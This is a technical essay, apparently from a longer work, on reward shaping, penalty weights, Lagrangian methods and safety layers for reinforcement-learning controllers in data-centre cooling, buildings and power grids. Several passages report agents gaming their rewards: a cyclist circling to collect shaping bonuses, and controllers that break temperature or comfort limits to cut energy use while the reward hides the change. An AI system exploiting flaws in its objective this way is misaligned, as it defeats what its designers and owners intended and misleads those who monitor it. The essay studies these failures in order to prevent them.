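Reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide an agent towards its goal, can go badly wrong. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

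In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a short path on which each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1. Each round trip therefore earns 1, and without discounting the agent does better to go back and forth forever than to finish.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add guidance without this risk. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds

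F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Every policy that is optimal with this extra term is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

The reason is that the potentials cancel. Over a whole run, the discounted sum of the extra terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the starting state's potential remains, and the policy cannot affect it. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The cancellation is complete only if the run continues indefinitely or the potential is zero in the final state. If training episodes stop after a day of five-minute steps and the discount factor is 0.99, about 6% of the last state's potential remains.

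For a data centre with a 27 °C limit, the potential could be minus the number of degrees by which the hottest rack exceeds 24 °C. If the rack warms from 25 to 26 °C, the agent immediately loses 0.98, well before any violation. If the rack then cools back to 25 °C, the agent gains 1.01. The discounted total is about 0.02, the same as for staying at 25 °C throughout, so the agent cannot earn extra reward by repeatedly heating and cooling the rack.

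The theorem also shows that potential-based shaping adds little. As Klassen explains, it lowers the value of a state and of every action in that state by Φ(s), so the advantage, which is the difference between the two, is unchanged. Shaping helps because the designer's estimate of danger supplies part of what the critic would otherwise have to learn, and the agent receives it without delay. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, but a designer who knew those values would have little need to train an agent.

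*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested the method on a humanoid robot and found that it improved learning speed only marginally. However, the shaped rewards were easier to tune because they were much less sensitive to the size of the added terms. This fits the theorem, since multiplying the potential by ten does not change the best policy.

Such shaping would be easy to apply to Chen and colleagues' dryer. The simulator calculates the energy used in each module, so the designer could set the potential to minus the energy used so far, as long as the agent can observe that total. Without discounting, the agent would then be penalised for energy use module by module and receive the baseline figure at the end, and the total reward for each run would not change.

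### Shaping that creates a new proxy

Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, potential-based shaping and multiplying the whole reward by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed not to make a worse policy optimal. Most of the guidance that designers add to cooling rewards has no such guarantee.

Suppose the designer of the example facility wants an early warning and subtracts 0.05 from the reward at every step for each degree above 24 °C. Holding the racks at 26 °C would then reduce the reward by 0.10 per step, as much as using 35 kW of cooling power would, although 26 °C is safe. The agent would gain reward by using up to 35 kW more to cool the racks to 24 °C, which would raise PUE by up to 0.035. With the potential-based version, the agent loses reward when the racks warm up, but it has no lasting reason to keep them colder than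 the original reward requires.

The penalties that Achiam and colleagues and Gao and colleagues add are not potential-based either, so their agents may stay further from danger than the stated limit requires. This extra margin may be justified when a violation could destroy equipment. The penalty in *DCcluster-Opt* for setpoints near the ends of their range is harder to justify, because it applies at every step the setpoint stays there. A potential-based version would subtract reward when the agent moved the setpoint towards the end of its range and restore it when the agent moved the setpoint back.

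Neither version would correct a reward that was already wrong. If the best policy under the original reward overcools the racks, it remains the best policy under potential-based shaping, which may help the agent find it sooner.

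## Setting the weight of a penalty

Potential-based shaping cannot correct badly chosen weights in the original reward. If the weight on overheating is too low, the agent gains reward by letting racks run hot to save power. A very high weight removes that incentive but increases the noise from rare violations. Optimisation theory gives the lowest weight that works, which depends on how much energy the last degree of cooling takes.

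### The shadow price of a temperature limit

Let v be the number of degrees by which the hottest rack at the example facility exceeds its limit of 27 °C. Warmer racks need less cooling, but each further degree saves less than the one before. Near the limit, the cooling power in kilowatts might be

C(v) = 350 − 12v + v²

At the limit, the plant uses 350 kW, and its power changes by 12 kW per degree for small changes in temperature. This rate is the limit's shadow price, the extra power needed per degree to meet a slightly stricter limit. An engineer could estimate it by holding the racks at 26.5 °C and then at 27.5 °C in similar conditions and comparing the power.

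If a linear penalty replaces the limit, the agent minimises C(v) + w·v whenever v is above zero. Just above the limit, a further degree saves 12 kW and adds a penalty of w.

- If w is more than 12, exceeding the limit never pays. The best choice is v = 0, exactly as under a hard constraint.
- If w is less than 12, the best choice is v = (12 − w)/2.

With a weight of 8, the agent runs the racks 2 °C too hot and uses 330 kW. PUE falls from 1.43 to 1.41, but only because the agent saves electricity by not fully meeting the temperature requirement. Raising the weight from 13 to 1,300 does not change the best policy, which is why mathematicians call the linear penalty exact.

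The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* illustrates the result with the even simpler problem of minimising x while keeping it at 1 or more. With a penalty of μ per unit of shortfall, the objective has a slope of 1 − μ below x = 1. If μ is greater than 1, the minimum is at x = 1. If μ is less than 1, the objective keeps falling as x decreases, and the requirement has no effect. When several constraints share one weight, that weight must exceed the largest of their shadow prices.

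The shadow price of a single limit in a cooling plant changes with the weather and the server load. If the last degree of cooling needed to meet the limit takes 2 kW on a cold night and 30 kW on a hot afternoon, a penalty weight of 12 kW per degree enforces the limit at night but not in the afternoon.

### Squared and smooth penalties

A squared penalty, w·v², has a slope of zero at the limit, so a tiny violation adds almost no penalty while still saving energy at 12 kW per degree. The optimal violation in the example becomes v = 6/(1 + w), which no finite weight reduces to zero. A weight of 1 leaves the racks 3 °C too hot, a weight of 5 leaves them 1 °C too hot and a weight of 59 leaves them 0.1 °C too hot.

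According to the textbook chapter, very large weights also slow many optimisation methods, because they make the objective extremely steep in some directions but not in others. The leftover violation can still be used to estimate the shadow price, because the slope of the penalty at the solution approaches that price as the weight grows. With a weight of 59 and a violation of 0.1, the slope is 2 × 59 × 0.1 = 11.8, close to the true value of 12.

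Softplus, the smooth penalty in several of the data centre rewards described earlier, behaves differently because it starts to rise below the limit. In the example, a softplus weight of 12 leaves the racks about 1.3 °C above the limit, and a weight of 24 holds them exactly at it. A weight of 48 cools them to 0.9 °C below the limit, which takes 12 kW more than necessary. Changing the weight therefore changes the temperature the controller holds, and a designer who doubles the weight for safety also raises PUE.

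Designers of model predictive control (MPC) often add a linear term to a smooth penalty to make it exact. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that the penalty may not be exact if this term is too small, but that a large term may also do harm.

### Savings that come in jumps

The threshold of 12 works because each further degree saves less than the last. In a real plant, the savings can jump. Suppose a small violation still saved only 12 kW per degree, but running 3 °C above the limit allowed the plant to switch off a whole chiller and save 90 kW in total. The weight would then have to exceed 30, which is 90 kW divided by 3 °C.

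Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a case in which no weight works. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the solution is x = π/6. A designer who instead minimises cos x + c·sin x gets x = π/2 for any weight c below 1, which breaks the limit. Any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which meets the limit with far more margin than necessary.

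This failure occurs because the penalty applies to all of sin x, including the part within the limit. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties that apply only to the excess from their objection, and such a penalty does solve this problem if its weight is above 1.73, about three times the shadow price of 0.58. Most cooling rewards penalise only the degrees above a limit, so the objection applies more directly to rewards that penalise all power use to stay within a power budget.

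### The Lagrangian method

In the Lagrangian method, the designer chooses the limit and training adjusts the weight. After each batch, the algorithm compares the average violation v̄ with a tolerated level d:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(v̄ − d))

Here λ is the current weight and η is a step size. With η = 100 and a tolerance of 0.01 °C, an average violation of 0.05 °C raises the weight by 4, and a batch without violations lowers it by 1. If the updates settle, the weight ends up near the shadow price.

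Ramirez and colleagues note that a fixed penalty is the special case in which the step size η is zero. They consider η easier to choose than a weight, because a poor choice of η makes training less effective but does not change the problem being solved. In one test, they trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers, spread over six orders of magnitude, as fixed weights and as step sizes. None of the fixed weights brought the average within one percentage point of 70%, while 15 of the step sizes did. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.

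The method became popular after fixed weights did badly in several experiments. In a 2017 test by Achiam and colleagues with a circle-running robot, weights of 1 and 5 failed in opposite ways. Their algorithm instead calculates a new weight for every policy update.

A year later, *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) tested the same weights on six simulated robots. Each robot had to move while keeping its average motor torque below 25%, to make its motors last longer. The table gives average torque, with the task reward in brackets.

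| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight of 0.1 | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% (94) | 32.8% (17) | 24.0% (73) |
| Walker | 24.6% (3,364) | 13.6% (824) | 25.2% (592) |
| Hopper | 31.5% (2,611) | 15.7% (866) | 26.0% (1,139) |
| Humanoid | 28.6% (617) | 28.5% (1,152) | 24.3% (606) |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8% (2,990) | 13.9% (−0.4) | 26.7% (1,547) |
| Ant | 36.7% (1,313) | 16.6% (1,012) | 15.2% (1,032) |

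The same penalty weight of 0.1 left two robots above the torque limit. It reduced the ant's reward by about a quarter and the half-cheetah's reward to zero.

The Lagrangian method brought all but three robots to the limit or below it, and those three ended slightly above. It did badly on the walker. Without any penalty, the walker met the limit and earned 3,364. With the Lagrangian method, it used slightly more torque and earned only 592. The walker's ideal penalty weight was zero, so the penalty may have pushed training towards a poor policy early on, from which it never recovered.

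### Overshoot, oscillation and averages

The Lagrangian weight is a running total of past violations, so it responds late. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) compares it to an integral controller, which adjusts a machine according to its accumulated error and tends to overshoot. The weight keeps rising until the violations stop, by which time it is too high and the agent becomes overcautious. The weight then falls until violations return, and the cycle can repeat.

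Recovery is especially slow when the requirement is strict. If a policy must be safe 99.9% of the time but starts out safe only 50% of the time, one early update adds 0.499 to the running total. Once the policy is perfectly safe, each update subtracts only 0.001, so undoing that one early update takes 499 later ones. Peng and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a term that depends on the current violation and by slowing or stopping the growth of the running total while violations are large. This reduced oscillation in a car-following simulation, and they also used the method on a real robot that had to avoid a moving obstacle.

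Achiam and colleagues trained a robot to run in a circle, using a Lagrangian method to update the penalty weight. The robot roughly met its safety limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350. The weight needed to enforce the limit then rose faster than the updates could raise the actual weight, and violations spiked. In a simpler task, they started the weight at 1,000 instead of zero, which prevented violations but could greatly reduce the reward.

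Even when the weight settles, it controls only the average violation. An average of 0.01 °C over a year adds up to about 88 degree-hours, which would allow a rack to run 10 °C too hot for almost nine hours. Peng and colleagues estimate that a policy that only just meets a limit on its expected violation exceeds that limit in roughly half of all runs. They instead limit the probability that any violation occurs during a run.

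The weight may also never settle at a value that produces a usable policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that moves between a base and two sites. It must leave the base after each step there, spend at least a third of its time at each site, and otherwise be at the base as much as possible. The robot can meet all these requirements by choosing at random between its two permitted moves.

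No fixed weights reliably make the robot visit both sites and return to the base. Suppose each step at the base gives a reward of 1. If one site gives more than the other, the robot never needs to visit the one with the lower reward. If both give the same amount below 1, it returns to the base every second step and has too little time left for the sites. If both give more than 1, it stays at a site and never returns to the base. If the base and both sites all give 1, every policy scores the same.

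A Lagrangian method keeps switching between these behaviours. The time at each site is correct on average over a long run, but a policy saved at any one moment may be wrong. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore give the policy the current weights as an input and keep updating them during operation. They prove that the robot then meets the requirements over time and performs close to the best possible.

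### Soft and hard comfort limits in the Smart Buildings study

In November 2026, Chen and colleagues compared penalties and hard constraints in the Smart Buildings Challenge, keeping everything else in the controllers the same. The challenge scores a controller by adding 0.6 times its comfort loss, 0.2 times its energy cost and 0.2 times its carbon emissions, so lower scores are better. Comfort loss, the share of productivity that occupants lose, grows linearly up to 5 °C outside the comfort band, so the score includes a linear penalty for ordinary violations.

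The MPC controller used a simple thermal model to predict each zone's temperature five minutes ahead and chose the cheapest settings. One version could use only settings that the model predicted would keep every zone within its band. If no such settings existed, as when a cold building was warming up, it minimised the violation first. The other version could let zones leave the band but incurred a linear penalty with a fixed weight.

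Chen and colleagues tested both on 30 training scenarios and 48 buildings they had not used for tuning. The results are in thousandths, and the comfort and energy columns add up to the score, apart from rounding.

| Treatment of comfort | Comfort, training | Energy and carbon, training | Score, training | Comfort, unseen | Energy and carbon, unseen | Score, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 0.16 | 8.34 | 8.50 | 0.59 | 10.47 | 11.06 |
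| Weight of 100,000 | 0.16 | 8.34 | 8.50 | 0.59 | 10.47 | 11.06 |
| Weight of 10,000 | 0.16 | 8.32 | 8.48 | 1.10 | 10.39 | 11.49 |
| Weight of 3,000 | 1.04 | 8.10 | 9.14 | 44.75 | 8.21 | 52.97 |
| Weight of 1,000 | 137.5 | 4.64 | 142.2 | 629.0 | 1.89 | 630.9 |

The highest weight gave the same results as the hard constraint, as the theory predicts. With a weight of 1,000, the controller largely stopped heating and cooling the buildings to a comfortable temperature. Its energy use and carbon emissions fell by 44% in the training scenarios and by 82% in the unseen buildings, so an owner who looked only at energy would have seen a large improvement.

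The table also gives an estimate of the shadow price. Lowering the weight from 10,000 to 3,000 in the training scenarios saved 0.22 in energy and carbon and added 0.88 to the comfort part of the score, or 1.47 before applying the challenge's comfort weight of 0.6. Each unit of unweighted comfort loss therefore saved about 0.15. The comfort weight is about four times that, so under the challenge's scoring, the lost comfort far outweighs the savings. This estimate is an average over a range of weights, and the shadow price in a particular building at a particular time may be quite different.

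A weight of 10,000 was the best penalty on the training buildings, where it scored 0.2% better than the hard constraint. On the 48 unseen buildings, it scored 3.9% worse, mostly because of a few buildings; only six were more than 1% worse. Scores were 11.6% worse in Phoenix and 4.9% worse in Minneapolis, but the same in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. On the challenge's hidden test buildings, the two versions scored almost the same, at 0.01184 and 0.01185. A weight tuned on a few buildings can therefore fail where the shadow price is higher, although such tuning is not always harmful.

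For an MPC controller, the remedy is the hard constraint or a weight far above any likely shadow price. A learning agent has to discover the penalty's effect from experience, and for it a weight that was sufficient in theory turned out not to be enough.

### The same comparison with learning agents

Chen and colleagues then trained PPO agents to control the airflow and heating in each zone. All the agents had the same network and the same information from the thermal model, but treated comfort in three ways:

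- Fixed penalty: the agent trained on the challenge's own score, with its comfort weight of 0.6.
- Lagrangian: training multiplied the comfort term by a number that started at 1 and rose while comfort loss was above a threshold.
- Projection: before each action took effect, the software replaced it with the nearest action that the model predicted would keep the zone within its band.

The agents were tested on the first seven days of four scenarios held out of training. The table gives the average loss in thousandths, with the part due to discomfort in brackets.

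| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 150,000 | 68.8 (11.3) | 67.1 (8.7) | 54.0 (0.12) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

The projected agent led early because it met the comfort requirement from the start. Between 50,000 and 150,000 steps, about half of the improvement under the fixed and Lagrangian penalties came from comfort, while nearly all of the projected agent's improvement came from energy and carbon. Its training curve was therefore a much better guide to energy savings at that stage.

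The fixed-penalty agent never learned to keep the buildings comfortable, although its penalty weight was about four times the estimated shadow price. Between 1.2 and 3 million steps, its discomfort doubled and its energy and carbon fell by a third, but its total loss hardly changed, so a designer watching only the reward would have missed both changes.

By the end, the fixed-penalty and Lagrangian agents had almost the same energy and carbon, at 25.9 and 26.4. Nearly all of the Lagrangian agent's advantage was in comfort, and this improvement apparently took very little extra energy.

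Chen and colleagues suspect that the fixed penalty failed because all zones shared one reward. In a building with many zones, a violation in one zone changes that reward only slightly, so the agent gets little information about which action caused it. The Lagrangian multiplier gave violations more weight. It reached 19 to 30 within 400,000 steps and 50 and 61 in the two longest runs, which put the weight on comfort at roughly 200 times the shadow price.

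The multiplier was still rising when training ended, because average comfort loss fell below the threshold only in batches with an almost empty building. It had not settled at the shadow price, and the method worked more like a penalty that kept growing. The study does not include an agent with a fixed weight 20 or 50 times higher, so it cannot separate the benefit of adjusting the weight from the benefit of using a larger one. The underwater-vehicle study has a similar limitation.

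The projected agent's later decline is also unexplained. From about 1.3 million steps, its energy and carbon rose in both runs while comfort stayed the same. The increase also appeared in the training scenarios, so it was not a failure to adapt to new ones. It was gradual and did not begin when the researchers restarted the optimiser. The agent was also exploring less over time, so exploration is an unlikely cause. The cause may be that PPO gives credit to the action the agent proposed, although the building received the corrected one. Chen and colleagues have not tested this.

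These comparisons use only three runs per method up to 400,000 steps and two after that. At 400,000 steps, the projected agent's runs ranged from 33 to 52, a range that includes the averages of the other two methods. The final Lagrangian runs (21 and 35) were clearly better than the projected ones (56 and 58), but two runs per method are too few to establish a general ranking. The Lagrangian results also depend on the researchers' choice of threshold and step size.

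The best submitted PPO agent on the hidden test buildings was the Lagrangian one after 1.2 million steps. It scored 0.0354, about three times the loss of either MPC controller. For this task, planning with a model mattered more than how the agent's reward treated comfort.

### Tuning rewards by trial and error

Most designers choose weights by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) asked 24 experienced practitioners about their most recent reward and found that 92% had used trial and error. It also cites *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023), which found the same in every publication it surveyed on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars.

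Each trial of a penalty weight can require a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven runs to find a weight that set about half of a neural network's parameters to zero, even though they halved the search range each time.

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning design a reward for a small grid game. The agent's goal is to spend as many steps as possible without being hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Each participant assigned a reward to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and chose an algorithm and its settings.

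Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat, even though the ranking of the states seems sensible. Most participants (83%), like this one, judged each state in isolation, whereas the agent maximises the total reward over many steps.

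Trial and error can also fit a reward to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards for the game with two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.8, and ranked them under each by how well the agents did. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. One reward did roughly seven times better with a discount factor of 0.8 than with 0.99. Rankings also differed widely between most pairs of algorithms.

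Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. The test replaced the algorithm and settings they had tuned the reward for, so they did not necessarily choose badly. The experiments also measured performance throughout training, which favoured rewards that agents learned from quickly. The game is far simpler than a cooling plant, but the results are a good reason to recheck the weights after changing the discount factor or algorithm.

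Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to state the real goal and another for training, which the designer can adjust. For a data centre, the owner could fix total energy and the temperature limits as the measure of success and let the engineer change the training reward freely. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) also proposes a check that measures how well a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a stakeholder's preferences. The result is only as reliable as the preferences the stakeholder gives.

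### When a requirement is worth less than it costs

Ramirez and colleagues argue that designers should use constraints instead of fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. They object that a penalty weight is difficult to find and that a penalty hides the decision to relax a requirement. In the cooling example, lowering the penalty weight from 13 to 8 has the same effect as raising the temperature limit from 27 to 29 °C, but it looks like routine tuning, whereas an owner can see and question a change to the limit.

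They accept that penalties suit preferences, and a temperature limit can express a preference. Suppose the servers at the example facility can safely run above 27 °C, but each extra degree causes wear that the owner values at 5 kW of electricity. The shadow price at the limit is 12 kW per degree, which is more than the wear is worth, so enforcing the limit strictly wastes money. With a penalty weight of 5 kW per degree, the best temperature is 3.5 °C above the limit, where the plant saves about 30 kW of cooling and incurs wear worth 17.5 kW. PUE falls to 1.40, and in this case the reduction reflects a trade-off the owner wants.

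Chen and colleagues found the same effect when they re-scored their MPC runs with less weight on comfort. At a comfort weight of 0.2, the hard constraint was still as good as the best penalty. At 0.06, below the shadow price of 0.15, a penalty did 1.8% better, and at 0.006 it did 28% better. The penalty needed a suitable weight in each case, so the owner still had to decide how much comfort was worth.

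A penalty also still works when the requirement cannot be met, as may happen during a chiller failure, whereas a hard constraint needs a separate rule for that case. For some requirements, a penalty is the only option unless a predictive model is available. Enforcing a temperature limit through the agent's actions, for example, requires a model that can predict which actions will keep the racks below the limit.

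## Hard constraints and the room they leave for improvement

If a designer can predict which actions will keep the racks below their temperature limit, software between the agent and the plant can check each action and replace any that would overheat a rack. The reward then needs no overheating penalty, with a weight to tune, and can be the negative of the site's total power. Every increase in reward is therefore a reduction in the power use the owner measures.

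This is the best argument for hard constraints, but they can also limit improvement in the intended metric. They may leave the agent few actions that save energy. If the designer enforces them through the reward, energy use may affect the reward in only a small share of steps. Correcting the agent's actions to meet the constraints can make it harder for the agent to learn from its own choices, and sometimes no action satisfies every constraint.

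### A safety layer for data centre cooling

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a safety layer for simulated data centres. Every 15 minutes, their agent chose the temperature and flow rate of the supply air. The air in the hot part of the hall had to stay at or below 32 °C. In a steady state, its temperature is

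T_hall = T_supply + P / (α · f)

Here P is the servers' power, f is the airflow and α is a constant the researchers fitted to past records. More advanced versions of the layer also predicted how the temperature would change within the 15 minutes. If the prediction exceeded 32 °C, the layer replaced the agent's action with the closest one that was safe according to the model.

The table compares two of these versions with an agent that had no safety layer and relied on the temperature terms in its reward to prevent overheating. The workload came from a real data centre with 4,000 servers.

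| Controller | Total power | Saving | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's built-in controller | 110.7 kW | | |
| Agent without a safety layer | 79.5 kW | 28.2% | 3,446 |
| Agent with a safety layer | 81.3 kW | 26.6% | 42 |
| Same, assuming the steepest rise in server load on record | 82.2 kW | 25.7% | 18 |

The most cautious version prevented 99.5% of the violations and gave up about 9% of the saving. Assuming the steepest rise in load is a form of safety margin, and it reduced the saving by about 1 kW. Wang and colleagues don't report how much these figures varied between runs, so a difference that small may be partly due to chance.

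Most of the saving would not have appeared in PUE. In a related test without the safety layer, the agent cut the site's total power by 20–25%. But server power also fell by more than 20%, because cooler supply air let the servers' fans slow down, so PUE would have fallen by at most about 6%.

### Fewer actions to choose from

A limit on a setpoint can be stricter than the requirement behind it. Suppose the hall must not exceed 32 °C and, at a fixed airflow, the servers warm the air by 10 °C at full load. The supply air can then be as warm as 22 °C. At half load the servers warm the air by only 5 °C, so the supply air could be at 27 °C. An operator who caps the supply air at 22 °C at all times rules out those five extra degrees when the load is low. Changing the reward cannot recover the lost energy saving, because the agent cannot choose the warmer air.

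A safety margin has a similar effect. At the example facility, cooling takes 350 kW with the hottest rack at its limit of 27 °C. Lowering that rack's temperature by one degree takes another 13 kW, and lowering it by a second degree takes another 15 kW. Suppose the old controller kept the hottest rack at 25 °C, which took 378 kW.

| Safety margin | Warmest permitted rack | Cooling power | Available saving |
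|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 °C | 350 kW | 28 kW |
| 1 °C | 26 °C | 363 kW | 15 kW |
| 2 °C | 25 °C | 378 kW | 0 kW |

A margin of 1 °C removes nearly half of the available saving, and a margin of 2 °C removes all of it.

The effect of the temperature target on cooling power depends on the controller as well as the plant. Wang and colleagues varied the target temperature of the hall from 20 to 24 °C. With the built-in controller, cooling power fell as the target rose, but with the agent it hardly changed. They attribute this to the agent already using almost the minimum power needed to remove the heat. A slightly stricter temperature limit would probably have increased the agent's energy use only a little.

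Meeting limits can be much more expensive in other systems. In one task from *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated power-system tasks, a single agent schedules 54 generators on a transmission network. An agent rewarded only for low operating cost spent £1.58 million a day, but its line-overload rate was 36%. A Lagrangian agent cut that rate to 6% but spent £3.50 million a day. A simple rule that switched on the cheapest generators first and ignored the line limits spent £2.89 million.

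The first agent appeared to save 45% compared with the rule, but much of that saving may have depended on overloading the lines. The Lagrangian agent spent 21% more than the rule. Some of the gap between the two agents may come from an unnecessarily expensive schedule found in training, rather than from the limits.

### Rewards that put energy last

Some designers enforce their most important requirements through the reward, in a fixed order. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha, 2025) does this for four chillers that serve nine buildings at an Australian university. Its PPO agent sets the flow of chilled water through each chiller, using a 24-hour forecast of cooling demand.

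The agent's electricity use affected its reward only if it met two requirements. The chillers had to supply as much cooling as the buildings needed, and the returning water had to stay between about 6.6 and 14 °C. If the agent broke either requirement, it received a large penalty, and if it broke both, the penalty was for the more important one. It could earn a positive reward only by meeting both. Musgrave and colleagues call these hard constraints, but they are soft constraints because the reward penalises violations without preventing them.

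With this design, the reward does not depend on energy in any step with a violation. If an untrained agent meets each of two requirements half the time, independently, energy affects the reward in a quarter of its steps. With five such requirements, that falls to 3%. Two actions that break the same requirement to the same degree can earn the same reward even if one uses twice as much power. The first large rise in the training curve therefore mainly reflects the agent learning to meet the requirements, and Musgrave and colleagues interpret their own curve the same way.

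Over two months, electricity use was still 28% lower under the agent than under the existing rules (66.5 MWh compared with 92.4 MWh). An agent that acted one step at a time, without the planning horizon, used about 74 MWh. The study does not compare the ordered reward with an ordinary weighted sum, so it cannot show whether the ordering helped. The savings also depend on power curves that the researchers fitted mostly to the chillers' past records.

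The average coefficient of performance (cooling delivered per unit of electricity) rose from 8.03 to 8.81, which alone would reduce electricity use by about 9%. If these averages are representative, the agent must also have supplied about 21% less cooling than the old rules did. Musgrave and colleagues do attribute part of the saving to matching supply and demand more closely. Here the constraint itself saved energy by discouraging the agent from overcooling the buildings.

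The agent ran chillers below their minimum load of 20% more often than the old rules did, but only for short periods when cooling demand was below 300 kW. Three of the chillers have a capacity of 1,700 kW each and a minimum of 340 kW, so at that demand they must either run below their minimum or overcool the buildings. The fourth has a capacity of 710 kW and can run down to 142 kW. When demand is lower than that, no choice of chillers avoids both problems.

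Agents trained with constraints can still violate them. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which agents try to keep a power grid running for a simulated month. On the smallest grid, with 14 substations, an ordinary PPO agent that switched lines and connections kept the grid running for 74% of the month on average.

A Lagrangian version of the agent controlled the same grid poorly and still often exceeded its limits, overloading lines more severely than the unconstrained agents did. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the whole task harder to learn. An agent that has not learned to control the grid will overload lines however large the penalty is.

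A hard rule worked much better on this grid. It made the agent do nothing while every line was below 95% of its capacity. With this rule, the PPO agent kept the grid running for 99% of the month, and a deep Q-network improved from 7% to 86%. Apparently many of the choices the rule removed were harmful. On the larger grids, the rule helped in every case, but no agent kept the grid running for more than a fifth of the month.

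### Credit for actions that never happened

Suppose a safety layer caps the supply air at 25 °C and the agent proposes 29 °C. The layer sends 25 °C to the plant, power use falls, and the agent receives a good reward. A policy-gradient algorithm such as PPO then makes the agent more likely to propose 29 °C again, although the plant never ran at that temperature.

An agent can still learn this way, because it can treat the layer as part of the plant. But proposals of 26, 29 and 35 °C all produce the same result, so the agent's proposals can drift far above the cap. If it mostly proposes temperatures near 35 °C, small random variations no longer change what the plant does, and the agent may never learn that 23 °C would use less total power.

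The correction can also waste energy. Wang and colleagues' layer chose the safe action closest to the agent's proposal, which is not necessarily the one that uses the least power. It could prevent overheating with colder air or more airflow, and one may use much more electricity than the other.

One remedy is to train the agent on the corrected action. This suits algorithms that learn from stored records, but PPO also requires the probability that its own policy would choose that action. Another remedy is to penalise the agent for each correction, which puts a penalty term back into the reward. When the possible actions are a fixed list, the designer can use masking, which gives forbidden actions a probability of zero before the agent chooses.

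Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, compared masking with overriding. Their agents decided every hour for three days which of 51 generators to keep on. Each generator had to stay on for a minimum time after starting and off for a minimum time after stopping. In one group of PPO agents, the software overrode any request that broke these rules, but training still used the original request. The other agents used masking.

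| Method | Generators on, average | Cost above the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal schedule | 12.9 | |
| PPO with overridden requests | 27.4 | 51% |
| PPO with masking | 25.6 | 41% |
| PPO with masking and a reward equal to the objective | 27.6–29.3 | 43–46% |
| PPO that first imitated optimal schedules, with the same reward | 14.8 | 2.6% |

The software overrode 70 to 110 requests per schedule, or 2–3% of all decisions. Masking removed the overrides, but the agents still kept about twice as many generators on as necessary. When Pramita and O'Sullivan used a different dispatch method to select the masked agents, the agents' cost was 46% above the optimum, so the benefit of masking may be only about five percentage points.

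The researchers attribute most of the problem to random exploration. During training, the agent decides on each generator separately and partly at random, so it sometimes switches off one that it needs. Each megawatt-hour of unmet demand carries a penalty of $12,533, while keeping a spare generator on typically costs $1,000 to $3,000 an hour, so spare generators are worth running during training. When the researchers tested the finished agents without random choices, the agents still ran spare generators they no longer needed, which added to costs.

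To test this explanation, Pramita and O'Sullivan took a policy that had learned from optimal schedules and added random switching while they trained it further. The policy kept 15.0 generators on without the added switching and between 17.0 and 19.1 with it. This is good evidence that exploration causes part of the excess, although the increase was smaller than they had predicted at the highest noise levels.

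A reward that equals the objective does not ensure good performance by itself, since agents that started from scratch with such a reward still spent over 40% more than necessary. The choice of reward made a clearer difference for agents that had first imitated optimal schedules. Replacing a reward that had extra guidance terms with the true objective reduced these agents' excess cost, including the penalties for unmet demand and surplus power, from 8.9% to 5.1%.

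### When no action satisfies every constraint

A safety layer needs a rule for when it can find no safe action. In a data centre, a pump might fail on a hot afternoon, leaving the racks above their temperature limit even with the coldest available air and the fans at full speed. At the campus chiller plant, very low demand creates a similar conflict.

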